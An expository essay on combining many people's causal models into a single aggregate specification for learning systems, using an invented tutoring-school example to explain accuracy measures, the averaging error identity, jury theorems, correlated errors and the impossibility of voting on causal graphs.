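# Combining Many People's Causal Models into One: Does It Give Learning Systems Better Specifications?

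## Causal models as specifications, and what it means for one to be accurate

A causal model is a person's set of beliefs about which factors affect which others, in what direction and how strongly. A doctor, for example, has a causal model of smoking, infection and cough. Anyone who tells a machine-learning system what to aim for draws on such beliefs, usually without writing them down. Researchers can write down many contributors' models and compute a single aggregate model from them. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, argue for doing this at scale, because each contributor holds only part of the picture. A lung specialist may know exactly how smoking leads to disease but have nothing to offer on the risks of foreign travel, while a general practitioner has some view on everything but is less reliable throughout. We need to define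 "accurate" before we can judge whether the aggregate model is more accurate than a typical contributor's, and whether a system trained on it does better.

### One model in four forms

In an invented example, a school is setting up tutoring software that decides what each pupil practises and when. The school wants pupils to remember the material a month later, so it asks 100 teachers what causes that. There are four factors: repetition (doing the same exercises many times in one sitting), spacing (spreading practice over several days), the score on a quiz the same day, and retention (still knowing the material after a month).

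Ada, one of the 100, thinks that repetition raises the same-day quiz score and that spacing lowers it slightly, because a pupil who spreads the work out has done less of it by the end of the day. Above all, she thinks that a high same-day score shows lasting learning, since pupils will mostly still be able to do in a month what they can do that day. She also thinks that spacing adds a little to lasting learning. A causal graph shows these beliefs as factors joined by arrows, called edges, that run from cause to effect.

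```
Repetition  --(+)-->  Quiz score
Spacing     --(-)-->  Quiz score
Quiz score  --(+)-->  Retention
Spacing     --(+)-->  Retention
```

A table of edge weights also gives the strength of each edge, on a scale from −1 to +1. The table needs no columns for repetition or spacing because nothing in Ada's model affects them.

| Cause | Direct effect on quiz score | Direct effect on retention |
|---|---|---|
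| Repetition | +0.7 | 0 |
| Spacing | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Quiz score | – | +0.7 |

A Bayesian network is a causal graph without cycles (a cycle is a chain of arrows that leads back to where it began) in which each factor has probabilities that depend on its direct causes. Lin and colleagues use a standard one called Asia, with eight factors and eight edges, about the diagnosis of lung disease. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of these separate probabilities. With S for spacing, R for repetition, Q for a high quiz score and M for retention, Ada's network reads

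P(S, R, Q, M) = P(S) × P(R) × P(Q | S, R) × P(M | S, Q).

She puts the chance of a high quiz score at 25% with neither repetition nor spacing, 95% with repetition alone, 5% with spacing alone and 75% with both. For retention her numbers are these:

| Quiz score | Spacing | Chance of retention |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 5% |
| Low | Yes | 25% |
| High | No | 75% |
| High | Yes | 95% |

In this example each edge weight equals a change in probability, so a high score adds 70 percentage points with or without spacing. In other Bayesian networks, one cause may matter only when another is present, and a single weight per edge cannot represent that.

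A fuzzy cognitive map uses the same weights, can contain cycles, and runs as a simple simulation. In the simplest version, each factor's next value is the weighted sum of its causes' current values. If repetition is held at 1 and the other factors start at 0, the quiz score is 0.7 after one step, and retention is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 after two steps and stays there. If spacing is held at 1 instead, retention settles at 0.2 + (0.7 × −0.2) = 0.06. Ada could also add an arrow from retention back to repetition, because teachers drill less once pupils remember. That would create a cycle, which the Bayesian network cannot contain.

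The predictions of a fuzzy cognitive map depend on its update rule as well as on the factors and links people draw. For *Participatory Development and Analysis of a Fuzzy Cognitive Map*, Penn, Knight and colleagues (2013) had eleven people from companies, local authorities and non-governmental organisations map what drives a bio-based economy in the Humber region of England. They then ran the 16-factor map under a weighted-sum rule and under an S-shaped rule that keeps every value between 0 and 1 (and, in their version, lets every factor sustain itself). Bio-based energy production came first both times, but finance moved from 13th place to 3rd, although the participants' beliefs about it hadn't changed. A score for such a map's predictions therefore partly reflects the choice of update rule.

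### How the questions shape the answer

Elicitation means drawing out and recording a person's causal model. One way is to ask about every pair of factors in turn. Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure*, did this with household objects. They asked, for example, whether the bulb of a desk lamp would still give light if someone removed the outlet, and counted a "no" as an edge from outlet to bulb. Other participants saw the same parts on a screen and drew the arrows themselves. For four kinds of lamp, the people who answered questions found 75% of the true edges and those who drew found 54%, but the questions also produced more false edges (18% of the possible ones, against 12%). With ten objects, most of them more complex, the difference in the number of edges grew, with an average of 21.8 per model from the questions and 8.4 from the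 drawings.

Pairwise questions therefore elicit more edges, both true and false. To separate people's accuracy from their willingness to report a link, Tatlidil and colleagues computed d′, which rises as people accept true edges more readily than false ones. For the lamps, d′ was 2.14 with pairwise questions and 1.46 with the other method. For the other ten objects, the gap was smaller, 0.92 to 0.67, and only three of the ten showed a significant difference individually.

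The method also can't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. A person who says that removing A stops C may mean a direct effect or one that runs through B, so the researchers deleted the direct edge wherever they found an indirect route. This rule suits the lamps but would give the wrong model in the tutoring example, where spacing affects retention both directly and through the quiz score. The number of questions also grows quickly, from 12 ordered pairs for four factors to 380 for twenty. Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown, in *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field*, found that pairwise questions produced relatively elaborate maps, but participants thought these represented their views less well than maps they had drawn freehand. Lin and colleagues describe a less demanding method, in which contributors say only which of two factors lies further upstream and how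 sure they are. It handles uncertain answers better but gives less detail about direct effects.

Drawing a causal model from a fixed list of factors is quicker, but the list can influence which causes people include. In *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* (2021), van den Broek, Luomba and colleagues first interviewed 30 Tanzanian fishers about the decline of the Nile perch and then gave them a tablet with pictures of 15 possible causes. The models made on the tablet contained 8.9 causes on average, compared with 3.7 in the interviews. Perhaps the pictures reminded the fishers of things they knew. The fishers may also have felt obliged to use the pictures, or become more engaged with the subject during the interview, which always came first. Four causes mentioned in the interviews, including fish migration, had no picture.

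When contributors draw their maps freely, they choose the factors themselves, and the researcher must then decide which words mean the same thing. Aminpour, Schwermer and Gray (2021), in *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?*, collected maps of the Baltic cod fishery from 33 people in this way, merged the terms and sent the maps back for checking. To compare the maps, they then added every factor that anybody had mentioned to each map, leaving it unconnected if the person had not included it. A fisher who never thought of water temperature therefore has the same row of zeros as one who considered it and judged it irrelevant. An aggregate model also conflates the two unless the researchers recorded "no effect" and "no opinion" separately.

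### From causal model to specification

A specification defines what a learning system should achieve or assume. Ada's causal model becomes one as soon as the school acts on it. Retention takes a month to measure and quiz scores are available every afternoon, so, given her edge of +0.7, it seems sensible to use the quiz score in place of retention. Because of that edge, the system's reward, the number it tries to maximize, goes up by one point for each high score. Her model can also supply the system's starting assumptions. For instance, if the system starts by assuming that repetition works, it tries repetition first and needs a good deal of evidence to give it up.

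Robotics provides an example of this last use. Basu, Tatlidil and colleagues (2025) collected causal models of objects from online volunteers and built them, flaws included, into the starting assumptions of a robot that had to plan without seeing everything relevant. In simulation, average reward doubled for assembling objects and rose 1.4-fold for troubleshooting. Basu, Kim and colleagues (2026) have since explored combining human causal models with large language models for the same kinds of task. Flawed beliefs about objects can evidently be useful, but whether they are depends on where the flaws are.

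Suppose that Ada is right about what affects the quiz but wrong about what affects retention. From a base of 15%, a high quiz score actually raises the chance of retention by only 10 percentage points, while spacing directly raises it by 60. A system rewarded for quiz scores will settle on repetition without spacing, which gives a high score 95% of the time. Ada's model predicts that 71.5% of pupils will then remember the material, only 6 points short of the best schedule, which combines repetition with spacing. In fact 24.5% will remember it, and the combined schedule would have given 82.5%. The mistake will not show up in the daily data, because the quiz scores are excellent.

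Suppose also that 70 of the 100 teachers hold Ada's model. Their error is a shared bias, meaning an error that many contributors make in the same direction.

### Three measures of accuracy

Two other teachers make different mistakes. Ben has the right strength for the effect of repetition on the quiz score and for the direct effect of spacing on retention, but draws no other edges. Cora draws all four edges and is right about what affects retention, but she thinks repetition barely helps the quiz score (+0.1) and spacing strongly lowers it (−0.8). An examiner could score their models in at least three ways: count the wrong edges, add up the errors in the strengths, or ask what each teacher expects to happen to retention when the school changes something.

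| Teacher | Wrong or missing edges | Total error in strengths | Predicted effect of repetition (truth: +7 points) | Predicted effect of spacing (truth: +58 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 1.0 | +49 | +6 |
| Ben | 2 | 0.3 | 0 | +60 |
| Cora | 0 | 1.2 | +1 | +52 |

Ada's model is perfect on edges, and Ben's is the worst. Ben's model is the most accurate on strengths, and Cora's is the least. Ben's and Cora's predictions are both close, but Ada's would lead the school to drill its pupils when it should spread the work out. Cora's large errors do little harm because they concern the quiz score, which barely affects retention. Her model would have done badly if the school had asked about quiz scores.

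The usual way to count wrong edges is the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges that someone must add, delete or reverse to reach the true graph. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, showed that this count can be a poor guide to the accuracy of a graph's predictions. They took a true graph with five factors and made two copies, each with one wrong edge. One copy had an extra arrow, and all 20 of its predictions about the effect of changing one factor on another were still right. The other had a reversed arrow, and 8 of its 20 predictions could be wrong, the most that one wrong edge can cause among five factors. These errors arise because anyone who uses that graph fails to allow for a common cause, a factor that influences both the thing changed and the outcome.

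A superfluous arrow is harmless if somebody later estimates the probabilities from data, as Peters and Bühlmann assume, because its estimated effect will then be about zero. Elicited models often break this assumption. If a teacher draws a needless arrow and writes +0.7 beside it, the model includes a direct effect that doesn't exist.

To score predictions, Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019), in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, recommend measures such as the total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each outcome after a change. For repetition without spacing, Ada expects 71.5% of pupils to remember and 28.5% to forget. The true figures are 24.5% and 75.5%, so her distance is ½ × (0.47 + 0.47) = 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Gentzel and colleagues scored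 computer-learned models of simulated data by edge count and by this distance, the two scores were only very weakly correlated. Yet of 91 papers from 2014 to 2018 that tested a method for causal modelling, 55% scored the structure of the graph and 14% the effects of interventions.

Even when the measure is fixed, which algorithm scores better can depend on the test case. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) compared two algorithms by structural Hamming distance and found that one did better on random graphs and the other on simple chains. The most important measure of a specification is how accurately it predicts the outcome the school cares about, under the changes the system can make. Checking edges and strengths is useful mainly for finding out why a prediction failed.

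### Better than whom?

The claim that the crowd beats the individual can mean several things. If 20 of the other 30 teachers think like Ben and 10 like Cora, averaging all 100 predictions of the effect of spacing, which is one way to combine the models, gives +21.4 points. The true effect is +58 points, so the crowd's prediction is off by 36.6.

The crowd's error is slightly smaller than the 100 teachers' average error of 37.4 points. It is much smaller than the error of the typical teacher, the median by accuracy, who is one of the Adas and is off by 52. But the crowd is less accurate than the Coras and far less accurate than the Bens, the best individuals, who are off by 2. The school would still choose wrongly, because the averaged prediction for repetition is +34.4, well above the figure for spacing.

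A combined prediction can have a smaller error than its members' average error and still be less accurate than the typical member. Suppose nine of ten teachers predict +60 for spacing and the tenth predicts −42. Their mean is +49.8, which is off by 8.2 points. The tenth teacher raises the average error to 11.8, but the typical teacher is off by only 2. So when a study reports only that a crowd beat the average error, most of its members may still have been more accurate than the crowd. Comparing the crowd with its best member is a harder test, and in one respect an unfair one, since often nobody knows who the best member is until the results are in. Where a short test can identify the most accurate teachers beforehand, the school should ask only them.

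### When the reference model is itself an opinion

All of this scoring requires a reference model against which to judge accuracy. In the tutoring example, the true structure is known because the example is invented. In practice, as *CausalGrade* (2026) notes, the true structure is usually unavailable, and researchers often turn to experts.

Deciding whether a causal model is accurate takes some judgement, even for a kerosene lamp. Tatlidil and colleagues agreed on their reference models among themselves and checked them against expert knowledge online. In their lamp model, the chimney cannot prevent smoke without fuel and fire, because there would be no smoke to prevent. A participant who reasoned that the chimney still works when the lamp is unlit would lose marks for interpreting the question differently.

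Komarasamy, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals*, had a language model propose causal graphs, scored these against the records of 3,856 pregnancies, and compared the result with a graph drawn up by experts. Their method recovered every edge in the experts' graph and found others that the experts had not listed. The researchers call the extra edges plausible, but a strict edge-by-edge comparison would count them as errors. The experts' graph cannot be used to decide whether the extra edges are correct, because the experts may have missed some real causal links.

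A worse problem arises when the experts and the contributors share a bias. If the school had drawn its reference model from a panel of experienced teachers who all thought like Ada, she would have scored full marks and Ben would have looked incompetent. Pooling more teachers like her would have brought the aggregate model closer to the reference but no closer to the truth. A high score against expert opinion shows that a model agrees with the experts, and how strongly it also indicates accuracy depends on how the experts formed their opinions.

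A causal model can be tested by intervening and comparing the result with the model's prediction. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) points out that this kind of test doesn't require a true graph, and *PACER* (2026) scores its models of gene activity by how far the predicted responses to an intervention deviate from the observed ones. The school could randomly assign classes to spaced practice and test them after a month. That trial would show that Ada's +6 is badly wrong, regardless of any panel's opinion, but it would leave the rest of her model untested.

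### Beliefs and aims

No trial could show that retention after a month is the right goal. A teacher whose pupils have an exam tomorrow may care about tomorrow's score and very little about next month. She may agree with Ben on every edge in the causal model of how memory works and still want a different tutor. She and the school disagree about aims, so there is no true value that averaging their views could bring them closer to.

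The two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse when asking people for their causal models. Penn and colleagues remark that users of fuzzy cognitive maps switch freely between reading a factor's value as active or inactive, good or bad, and important or unimportant. Only "active or inactive" is a plain matter of fact. The school should therefore ask its teachers separately how the quiz score affects retention and how much they care about each. If it asks how important the quiz score is, some will answer about memory and others about tomorrow's examination, and nobody will be able to tell from a recorded 0.7 which a teacher meant.

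## The mathematics of when averaging reduces error

The school has 100 causal models of how pupils learn. The simplest way to combine them is to average the teachers' weights for each edge, counting 0 where a teacher drew no edge. How much averaging helps depends mostly on whether the teachers make different mistakes or the same ones.

### The error identity

Take one edge whose true weight is w. Teacher i gives it the weight wᵢ, and the average of all the teachers' weights is m. Each teacher's error is the error of the average plus that teacher's own distance from the average:

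wᵢ − w = (m − w) + (wᵢ − m).

Squaring both sides gives

(wᵢ − w)² = (m − w)² + (wᵢ − m)² + 2(m − w)(wᵢ − m).

Now average this over all the teachers. The last term vanishes, because the distances above and below an average add up to zero. Rearranged, what remains is

(m − w)² = average of (wᵢ − w)² − average of (wᵢ − m)².

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the spread of the answers. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies this identity to AI forecasters and credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). The proof in *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) also covers weighted averages, so the identity still holds if the school gives some teachers' answers more weight than others.

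The school can apply it to one edge at a time and add up the results. With 70 teachers like Ada, 20 like Ben and 10 like Cora, the figures are these:

| Edge | True weight | Average weight | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition → quiz score | +0.7 | +0.64 | 0.0360 | 0.0324 | 0.0036 |
| Spacing → quiz score | −0.2 | −0.22 | 0.0440 | 0.0436 | 0.0004 |
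| Quiz score → retention | +0.1 | +0.50 | 0.2540 | 0.0940 | 0.1600 |
| Spacing → retention | +0.6 | +0.32 | 0.1120 | 0.0336 | 0.0784 |
| All four edges | | | 0.4460 | 0.2036 | 0.2424 |

Averaging removes at least 90% of the squared error on the two edges that lead to the quiz score, where only a minority of the teachers are wrong. On the two edges that lead to retention, which the school most needs to get right, it removes 37% and 30%, because the 70 Adas all make the same mistake there.

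A spread can't be negative, so the squared error of the averaged weights is never larger than the average individual squared error, whatever the contributors know. Suppose that 100 people who have never taught pick every weight at random between −1 and +1. On an edge with a true weight of +0.6, their average squared error will be about 0.69. Their average weight will be close to 0, so its squared error will be about 0.36. Averaging roughly halves the error, even though the aggregate model has practically no edges. A study that reports only that the aggregate's error was below the average individual error therefore doesn't show that the crowd knew anything.

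Squaring can also make the gain from averaging look larger than it is. If one teacher overrates an edge by 0.2 and another by 0.6, their average overrates it by 0.4, which is the same as their average error. No mistakes have cancelled, yet the teachers' average squared error is 0.20 and the squared error of their average is only 0.16, because squaring penalises the larger mistake more. Unsquared errors cancel only when some people guess too high and others too low, which management professor Jack Soll calls bracketing (Fuqua School of Business, *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*). The crowd's error in predicting the effect of spacing (36.6 points) was barely below the teachers' average error (37.4) because the Adas and the Coras all guessed too low and only the Bens guessed too high, by 2 points each.

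A school would not necessarily get a more accurate average by choosing teachers who disagree, even though the identity subtracts the spread. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that the spread and the average error cannot be adjusted independently, and that a more varied group may contain worse answers. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) tested this on professional forecasters' predictions of American economic output. The crowd's error tended to be larger when the forecasters disagreed more, partly because harder questions produced more disagreement. The rank correlation was 0.31 for the current quarter and 0.14 for a year ahead.

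### Better than average, worse than typical

The identity also explains the earlier example, in which nine teachers predicted +60 for spacing, a tenth predicted −42, and their average was less accurate than the typical teacher. The tenth teacher's answer raises the average squared error to about 1,004, far above the crowd's squared error of about 67. Without that teacher, the predictions would all have been the same, and their average would have been off by 2 points instead of 8.2.

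In one of the forecasts that Reia and Fontanari examined, about 85% of the 39 forecasters were more accurate than their average, because four gave answers that were far off. Across 8,650 forecasts of ten economic indicators, the average beat most of the forecasters 66.8% of the time and all of them 1.7% of the time. When Reia and Fontanari replaced the real forecasters with simulated ones whose answers were just as spread out but centred on the truth, the average beat most of them 99.8% of the time. The difference comes largely from shared bias, which the simulated forecasters did not have.

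The aggregate compares better with individuals when people answer many questions, as they do when they supply a whole causal model. In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) put 1,000 questions on 50 subjects to about 1,700 people online. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for multiple-choice ones. On a single question, the crowd ranked on average at the 66th percentile of individuals for numerical questions and the 60th for multiple-choice ones. Over all 20 questions on a subject, it ranked at the 86th or 87th percentile. Individuals who beat the crowd on one question usually fell behind on others, while the crowd seldom did very badly.

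The improvement was smaller where some people were consistently better than the rest. For retail prices, where nobody was reliably good, the crowd gained 32 percentile points when it was scored on the whole subject. For the populations of countries it gained only 13, because some people who knew geography kept beating it. Causal knowledge in a profession may well be more like geography than like prices, since teachers like Ben would be right about spacing in every class they taught.

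The school may also be able to find the Bens in advance. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) call a crowd wise if its average is expected to be closer to the truth than one member's answer. A simple average can fail this test if the school picks that member by skill instead of at random, but they prove that some other rule for combining the answers will always pass. Soll and his co-authors found, in the survey of economists that Reia and Fontanari used, that averaging the ten forecasters with the best recent records was more accurate than averaging everyone.

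### Voting on whether an edge exists

Some elicitation methods record only whether each edge exists. The natural counterpart of averaging is then a majority vote, and the classic result about majority votes is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem assumes that a question has one right and one wrong answer, that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. If p is greater than one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with every two voters added and approaches one as the group grows. If p is below one half, that probability falls towards zero.

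With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). That is 78% when p = 0.7 and 35% when p = 0.4. With 25 voters, at least 13 must be right:

P(majority right) = Σ (from k = 13 to 25) C(25, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁵⁻ᵏ,

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 25. For p = 0.7 this is about 98%, and for p = 0.4 it is about 15%. A vote therefore turns a modest individual tendency, in either direction, into something close to a rule.

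A causal graph will usually have edges of both kinds. People found 75% of true lamp edges through pairwise questions, but that is an average, and everybody may have found some edges while hardly anybody found others. Suppose that a graph poses ten yes/no questions, and that each teacher has a 0.7 chance of being right on eight of them and a 0.4 chance on the other two. On average, one teacher will get 6.4 right, and a majority vote of 25 teachers will get 8.2 right. A majority vote of a far larger crowd will almost always get the first eight right and the other two wrong.

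The probability of getting the entire graph right, however, rises and then falls as teachers are added. If votes on different edges are also independent, it is about 1% for one teacher, 3% for eleven, and 2% for 25. It then approaches zero, because a large crowd is almost certain to be wrong about the two hard edges. Whether extra teachers help therefore depends on whether the school needs most of the edges to be right or all of them.

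The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the same difficulty as a tension between the theorem's two premises, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters are independent. People may well be right more often than wrong over all the questions they face, but they are mostly wrong on some kinds of question, such as a trial in which a witness seems honest but is lying. Voters who rely on the same evidence are independent only if we hold that evidence fixed, and in some cases that evidence will mislead nearly everyone. A more realistic version of the theorem assumes only that the evidence is helpful more often than misleading. Larger groups then still do better on average, but even an infinitely large one will be wrong whenever the evidence is misleading. Teachers who see quiz results every afternoon but never see what pupils remember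 a month later are in that position.

### How many people a crowd is worth

Interviewing the teachers separately prevents them from copying one another, but their errors can still be correlated. They may have attended the same training college or read the same textbook. Suppose that each person's errors have variance V and that any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of the average of n such errors is

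V × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With k independent people it would be V/k. Setting the two equal shows how many independent people the crowd is worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

At r = 0.3, a hundred people are equivalent to 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent people. Ten are equivalent to 2.7, so the other ninety add roughly half a person. However many people the school recruits, the equivalent number can't exceed 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same general conclusion, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

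The formula covers errors that rise and fall together from one edge to the next. If every teacher also overrates every edge by 0.2, the correlation between their errors doesn't change, and the average will be 0.2 too high however many teachers there are.

Some of the best recent measurements come from language models that act as judges, because researchers can give them all the same thousand questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine models worth 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the models had the same individual weaknesses but erred independently.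 The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two similar tests the best model beat the majority vote. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

People may be less alike. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators on these tests were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, but that estimate comes from resampling the pooled answers as if the annotators were interchangeable. The tests also concern the meaning of sentences, and a profession's beliefs about its own work could easily be more uniform.

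A crowd can be useful even when its effective number is low. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), which were language models with various prompts, were worth about 2.6 independent votes, and the panel still outperformed every one of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn against using the number to predict how often a majority will be right. Three leading models in their tests were worth only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time because each model was accurate on its own. A mixed panel of eleven was worth 3.8 and was right 91.5% of the time. The number is more useful for judging how far to trust agreement. If 90 of 100 teachers draw the same edge and their errors are correlated at 0.3, their agreement is worth about as much as that of three independent teachers.

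### When a smaller group is more accurate

Under the correlation formula, each added person helps less than the last but never increases the error, whereas adding people to a majority vote can make it less accurate. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) showed this with a simple model of animals choosing between two options. Each animal votes according to either a cue that it observes independently of the other animals or a cue that looks the same to the whole group, choosing between the cues at random with fixed odds.

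Suppose the group consists of teachers instead of animals. Each teacher has a 75% chance of relying on experience with individual pupils, which gives the right answer 60% of the time, and otherwise follows a textbook that all of them own. The textbook has a 50% chance of being right. In a very large group, 45% of the teachers will be right from experience, 30% will be wrong from experience, and 25% will follow the textbook. If the textbook is right, 70% of the teachers vote correctly, but if it is wrong, only 45% do. The majority is therefore right only when the textbook is, which is half the time, even though only a quarter of the teachers use it.

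In a smaller group the proportions vary by chance. When the textbook is wrong, the teachers who are right from experience will sometimes form a majority. When it is right, the share of teachers who are right, 70% on average, will occasionally fall below half, but this is less common. With these numbers, a single teacher is right 57.5% of the time, a group of 17 about 65%, and a group of 101 about 58%. Kao and Couzin's general condition is that accuracy can approach 100% as groups grow only if more than half of the members, on average, hold correct information of their own. Where this fails, the most accurate group is finite and often small.

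They report that the condition held in 31% of the combinations of reliability and behaviour they considered. This is a share of the mathematical possibilities, so we can't infer from it how often real crowds meet the condition. In a second model, a disturbance such as a water current changes the reliability of everybody's observations at once, and the best group size was usually either one or infinity. So we can't use the result to choose a particular number of teachers, but we also can't presume that more are better. One field study of pooled causal models, described later, found that larger samples gave worse results.

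### From weights to graphs, predictions and choices

The guarantee that the error identity provides applies to the averaged weights. It need not survive what people do with those weights afterwards.

Researchers often simplify an averaged model by keeping only the edges above some cut-off. If the school keeps weights of at least 0.4, positive or negative, the true graph has two edges, from repetition to quiz score and from spacing to retention. The averaged model keeps the first but makes two mistakes. It drops the second, whose average weight is +0.32, and adds a false edge from quiz score to retention (+0.50). With the same cut-off, Ada's and Cora's graphs have two mistakes each and Ben's has none, so the average teacher makes 1.6. The aggregate graph is therefore worse than the average individual's, which was impossible for the weights. If the school lowers the cut-off to 0.3, the edge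 from spacing to retention returns and the aggregate has one mistake, while the teachers' scores don't change. Keeping or dropping edges can also leave a graph with cycles that no contributor drew.

Simulated predictions have a similar problem. The effect of one factor on another through a third is the product of two weights, and the average of several products is generally not the product of the averages. Suppose the true weights from repetition to quiz score and from quiz score to retention are both +0.3, so repetition raises retention by 0.09. One teacher believes the weights are +0.9 and +0.1, and another believes they are +0.1 and +0.9, so both correctly predict 0.09. Averaging their weights gives +0.5 and +0.5, which reduces the total squared error in the weights from 0.40 for each teacher to 0.08. But the averaged model predicts an effect of 0.25, which is less accurate than either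 teacher's prediction.

Cycles can widen the gap between the average of the maps' results and the result of the averaged map. In a fuzzy cognitive map with a weighted-sum rule, a factor that receives a steady input of 1 and feeds a fraction g of its own value back to itself settles at 1/(1 − g). If one person sets g to 0.5 and another sets it to 0.9, the factor settles at 2 in the first map and 10 in the second, an average of 6. In a map that uses the average g of 0.7, it settles at about 3.3.

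The school could run each teacher's model separately and average the predictions. The error identity then applies to the predictions themselves, so the squared error of the average prediction can't exceed the teachers' average squared error. But that leaves no single causal model for anyone to inspect or correct.

If the timetable has room for repetition or spacing but not both, the averaged model wrongly favours repetition (+32 points, against +21 for spacing), as the averaged predictions did. A teacher drawn at random would have correctly chosen spacing 30% of the time, even though the averaged model's squared error is smaller than the teachers' average squared error on every edge.

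## Why causal graphs cannot simply be put to a vote

The school could also ignore the strengths and let its teachers vote on each edge separately. But the edges in a causal graph constrain one another. If a Bayesian network has arrows from A to B and from B to C, it cannot also have one from C to A, because that would form a cycle. Even when no teacher's graph contains a cycle, the graph built from the winning edges may contain one.

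A combined graph without cycles is coherent, which anyone can check on paper, but it may still be wrong about what actually causes what.

### Three experts on famine

Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, imagine an aid agency that asks experts what causes famine in a region. The factors are rainfall, crop yields, political conflict and famine. Three experts, whom we can call Dina, Emil and Farah, agree rainfall affects crop yields. Dina thinks poor crops lead to famine and famine leads to conflict. Emil thinks famine leads to conflict and conflict damages the crops. Farah thinks conflict damages the crops and poor crops lead to famine.

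| Edge | Dina | Emil | Farah | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall → crop yields | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Crop yields → famine | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Famine → conflict | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Conflict → crop yields | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

Every edge in the table wins the vote, and the last three form a cycle that none of the experts drew. The agency can't use the result as a Bayesian network, because to work out the chance of poor crops it would need the chance of conflict, which depends on famine, which depends on the crops.

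The majority graph may still be fairly accurate. If Dina is right, it has one wrong edge, from conflict to crop yields, while Emil's and Farah's graphs each have two mistakes. If the agency kept only the edge that all three experts drew, it would have a coherent graph, but that graph would miss two of the three true edges and so have more mistakes than the incoherent majority graph.

Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, found the same pattern in elections, where one majority can prefer x to y, another y to z, and a third z to x. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) describes a similar problem in courts. A majority of judges may find that a contract forbade some action, and a majority may find that the defendant did it, yet a majority may also find the defendant not liable.

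### The theorem

The problem extends beyond majority voting. Bradley and colleagues prove that with three or more factors, no rule for combining causal graphs can satisfy four conditions at once.

Universal domain requires the rule to accept any combination of cycle-free graphs from the contributors. Acyclicity requires the combined graph to have no cycles. Non-dictatorship excludes any rule that always returns one particular person's graph. Unbiasedness has two parts, independence and neutrality. Independence means that whether an edge enters the combined graph depends only on who drew that edge. Neutrality means that the rule treats the presence and absence of an edge alike, so if everybody switched sides on an edge, the result would switch too. Majority voting among an odd number of people meets every condition except acyclicity.

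List sketches a proof for a wide class of voting problems, which runs roughly like this for causal graphs. A group of experts is a winning coalition for an edge if the edge enters the combined graph when they draw it and nobody else does. Unbiasedness implies that, however the experts are divided into two sides, exactly one side is a winning coalition. The same coalitions must win on every edge. If a group won on the edge from crop yields to famine but lost on the reverse edge, the other experts would win on the reverse edge. The combined graph would then contain both arrows, and so a cycle, whenever the two sides disagreed about the direction. A similar argument with three factors extends this to the other edges.

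Suppose Dina and Farah are a winning coalition, and so are Dina and Emil, as under majority voting. When the experts vote as in the table, the edges from crop yields to famine and from famine to conflict both enter the graph. To prevent a cycle, Emil and Farah must lose on the edge from conflict to crop yields. One side always wins, so Dina must be a winning coalition by herself. In general, the people shared by any two winning coalitions must also be a winning coalition. Repeating the argument gives smaller and smaller winning coalitions. They can't shrink to nobody, because edges that no one drew would then enter the graph, so they shrink to one person, the dictator.

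The theorem shows that any acceptable rule can produce a cycle, not that cycles are common. None of the conditions concerns whether the combined graph is true, so a rule could satisfy as many of them as the theorem allows and still produce an inaccurate graph.

### Ways around the theorem

Bradley and colleagues examine what happens when we relax each condition. One option is to relax universal domain, because some groups' disagreements can't create a cycle. For example, if the contributors agree on the order in which things happen, and that causes come before effects, every edge points forward in time. No cycle can then form, even if the combined graph includes edges that only one person voted for.

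In the tutoring example, practice comes before the quiz, and the quiz comes a month before the retention test. All 100 teachers drew the edges from repetition to the quiz score and from spacing to retention, and 80 drew the other two. A majority vote therefore gives a coherent graph with all four edges, which is also the true structure. But most teachers greatly overrate the effect of the quiz score on retention, and voting on edges does not correct this.

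An agreed order is harder to find for famine, because conflict can come before or after a harvest. The agency could put dates on its factors, so that this year's famine leads to conflict that damages next year's crops. It would then have more factors to ask about, and would have to interview the experts again, because their original answers don't show which year they had in mind.

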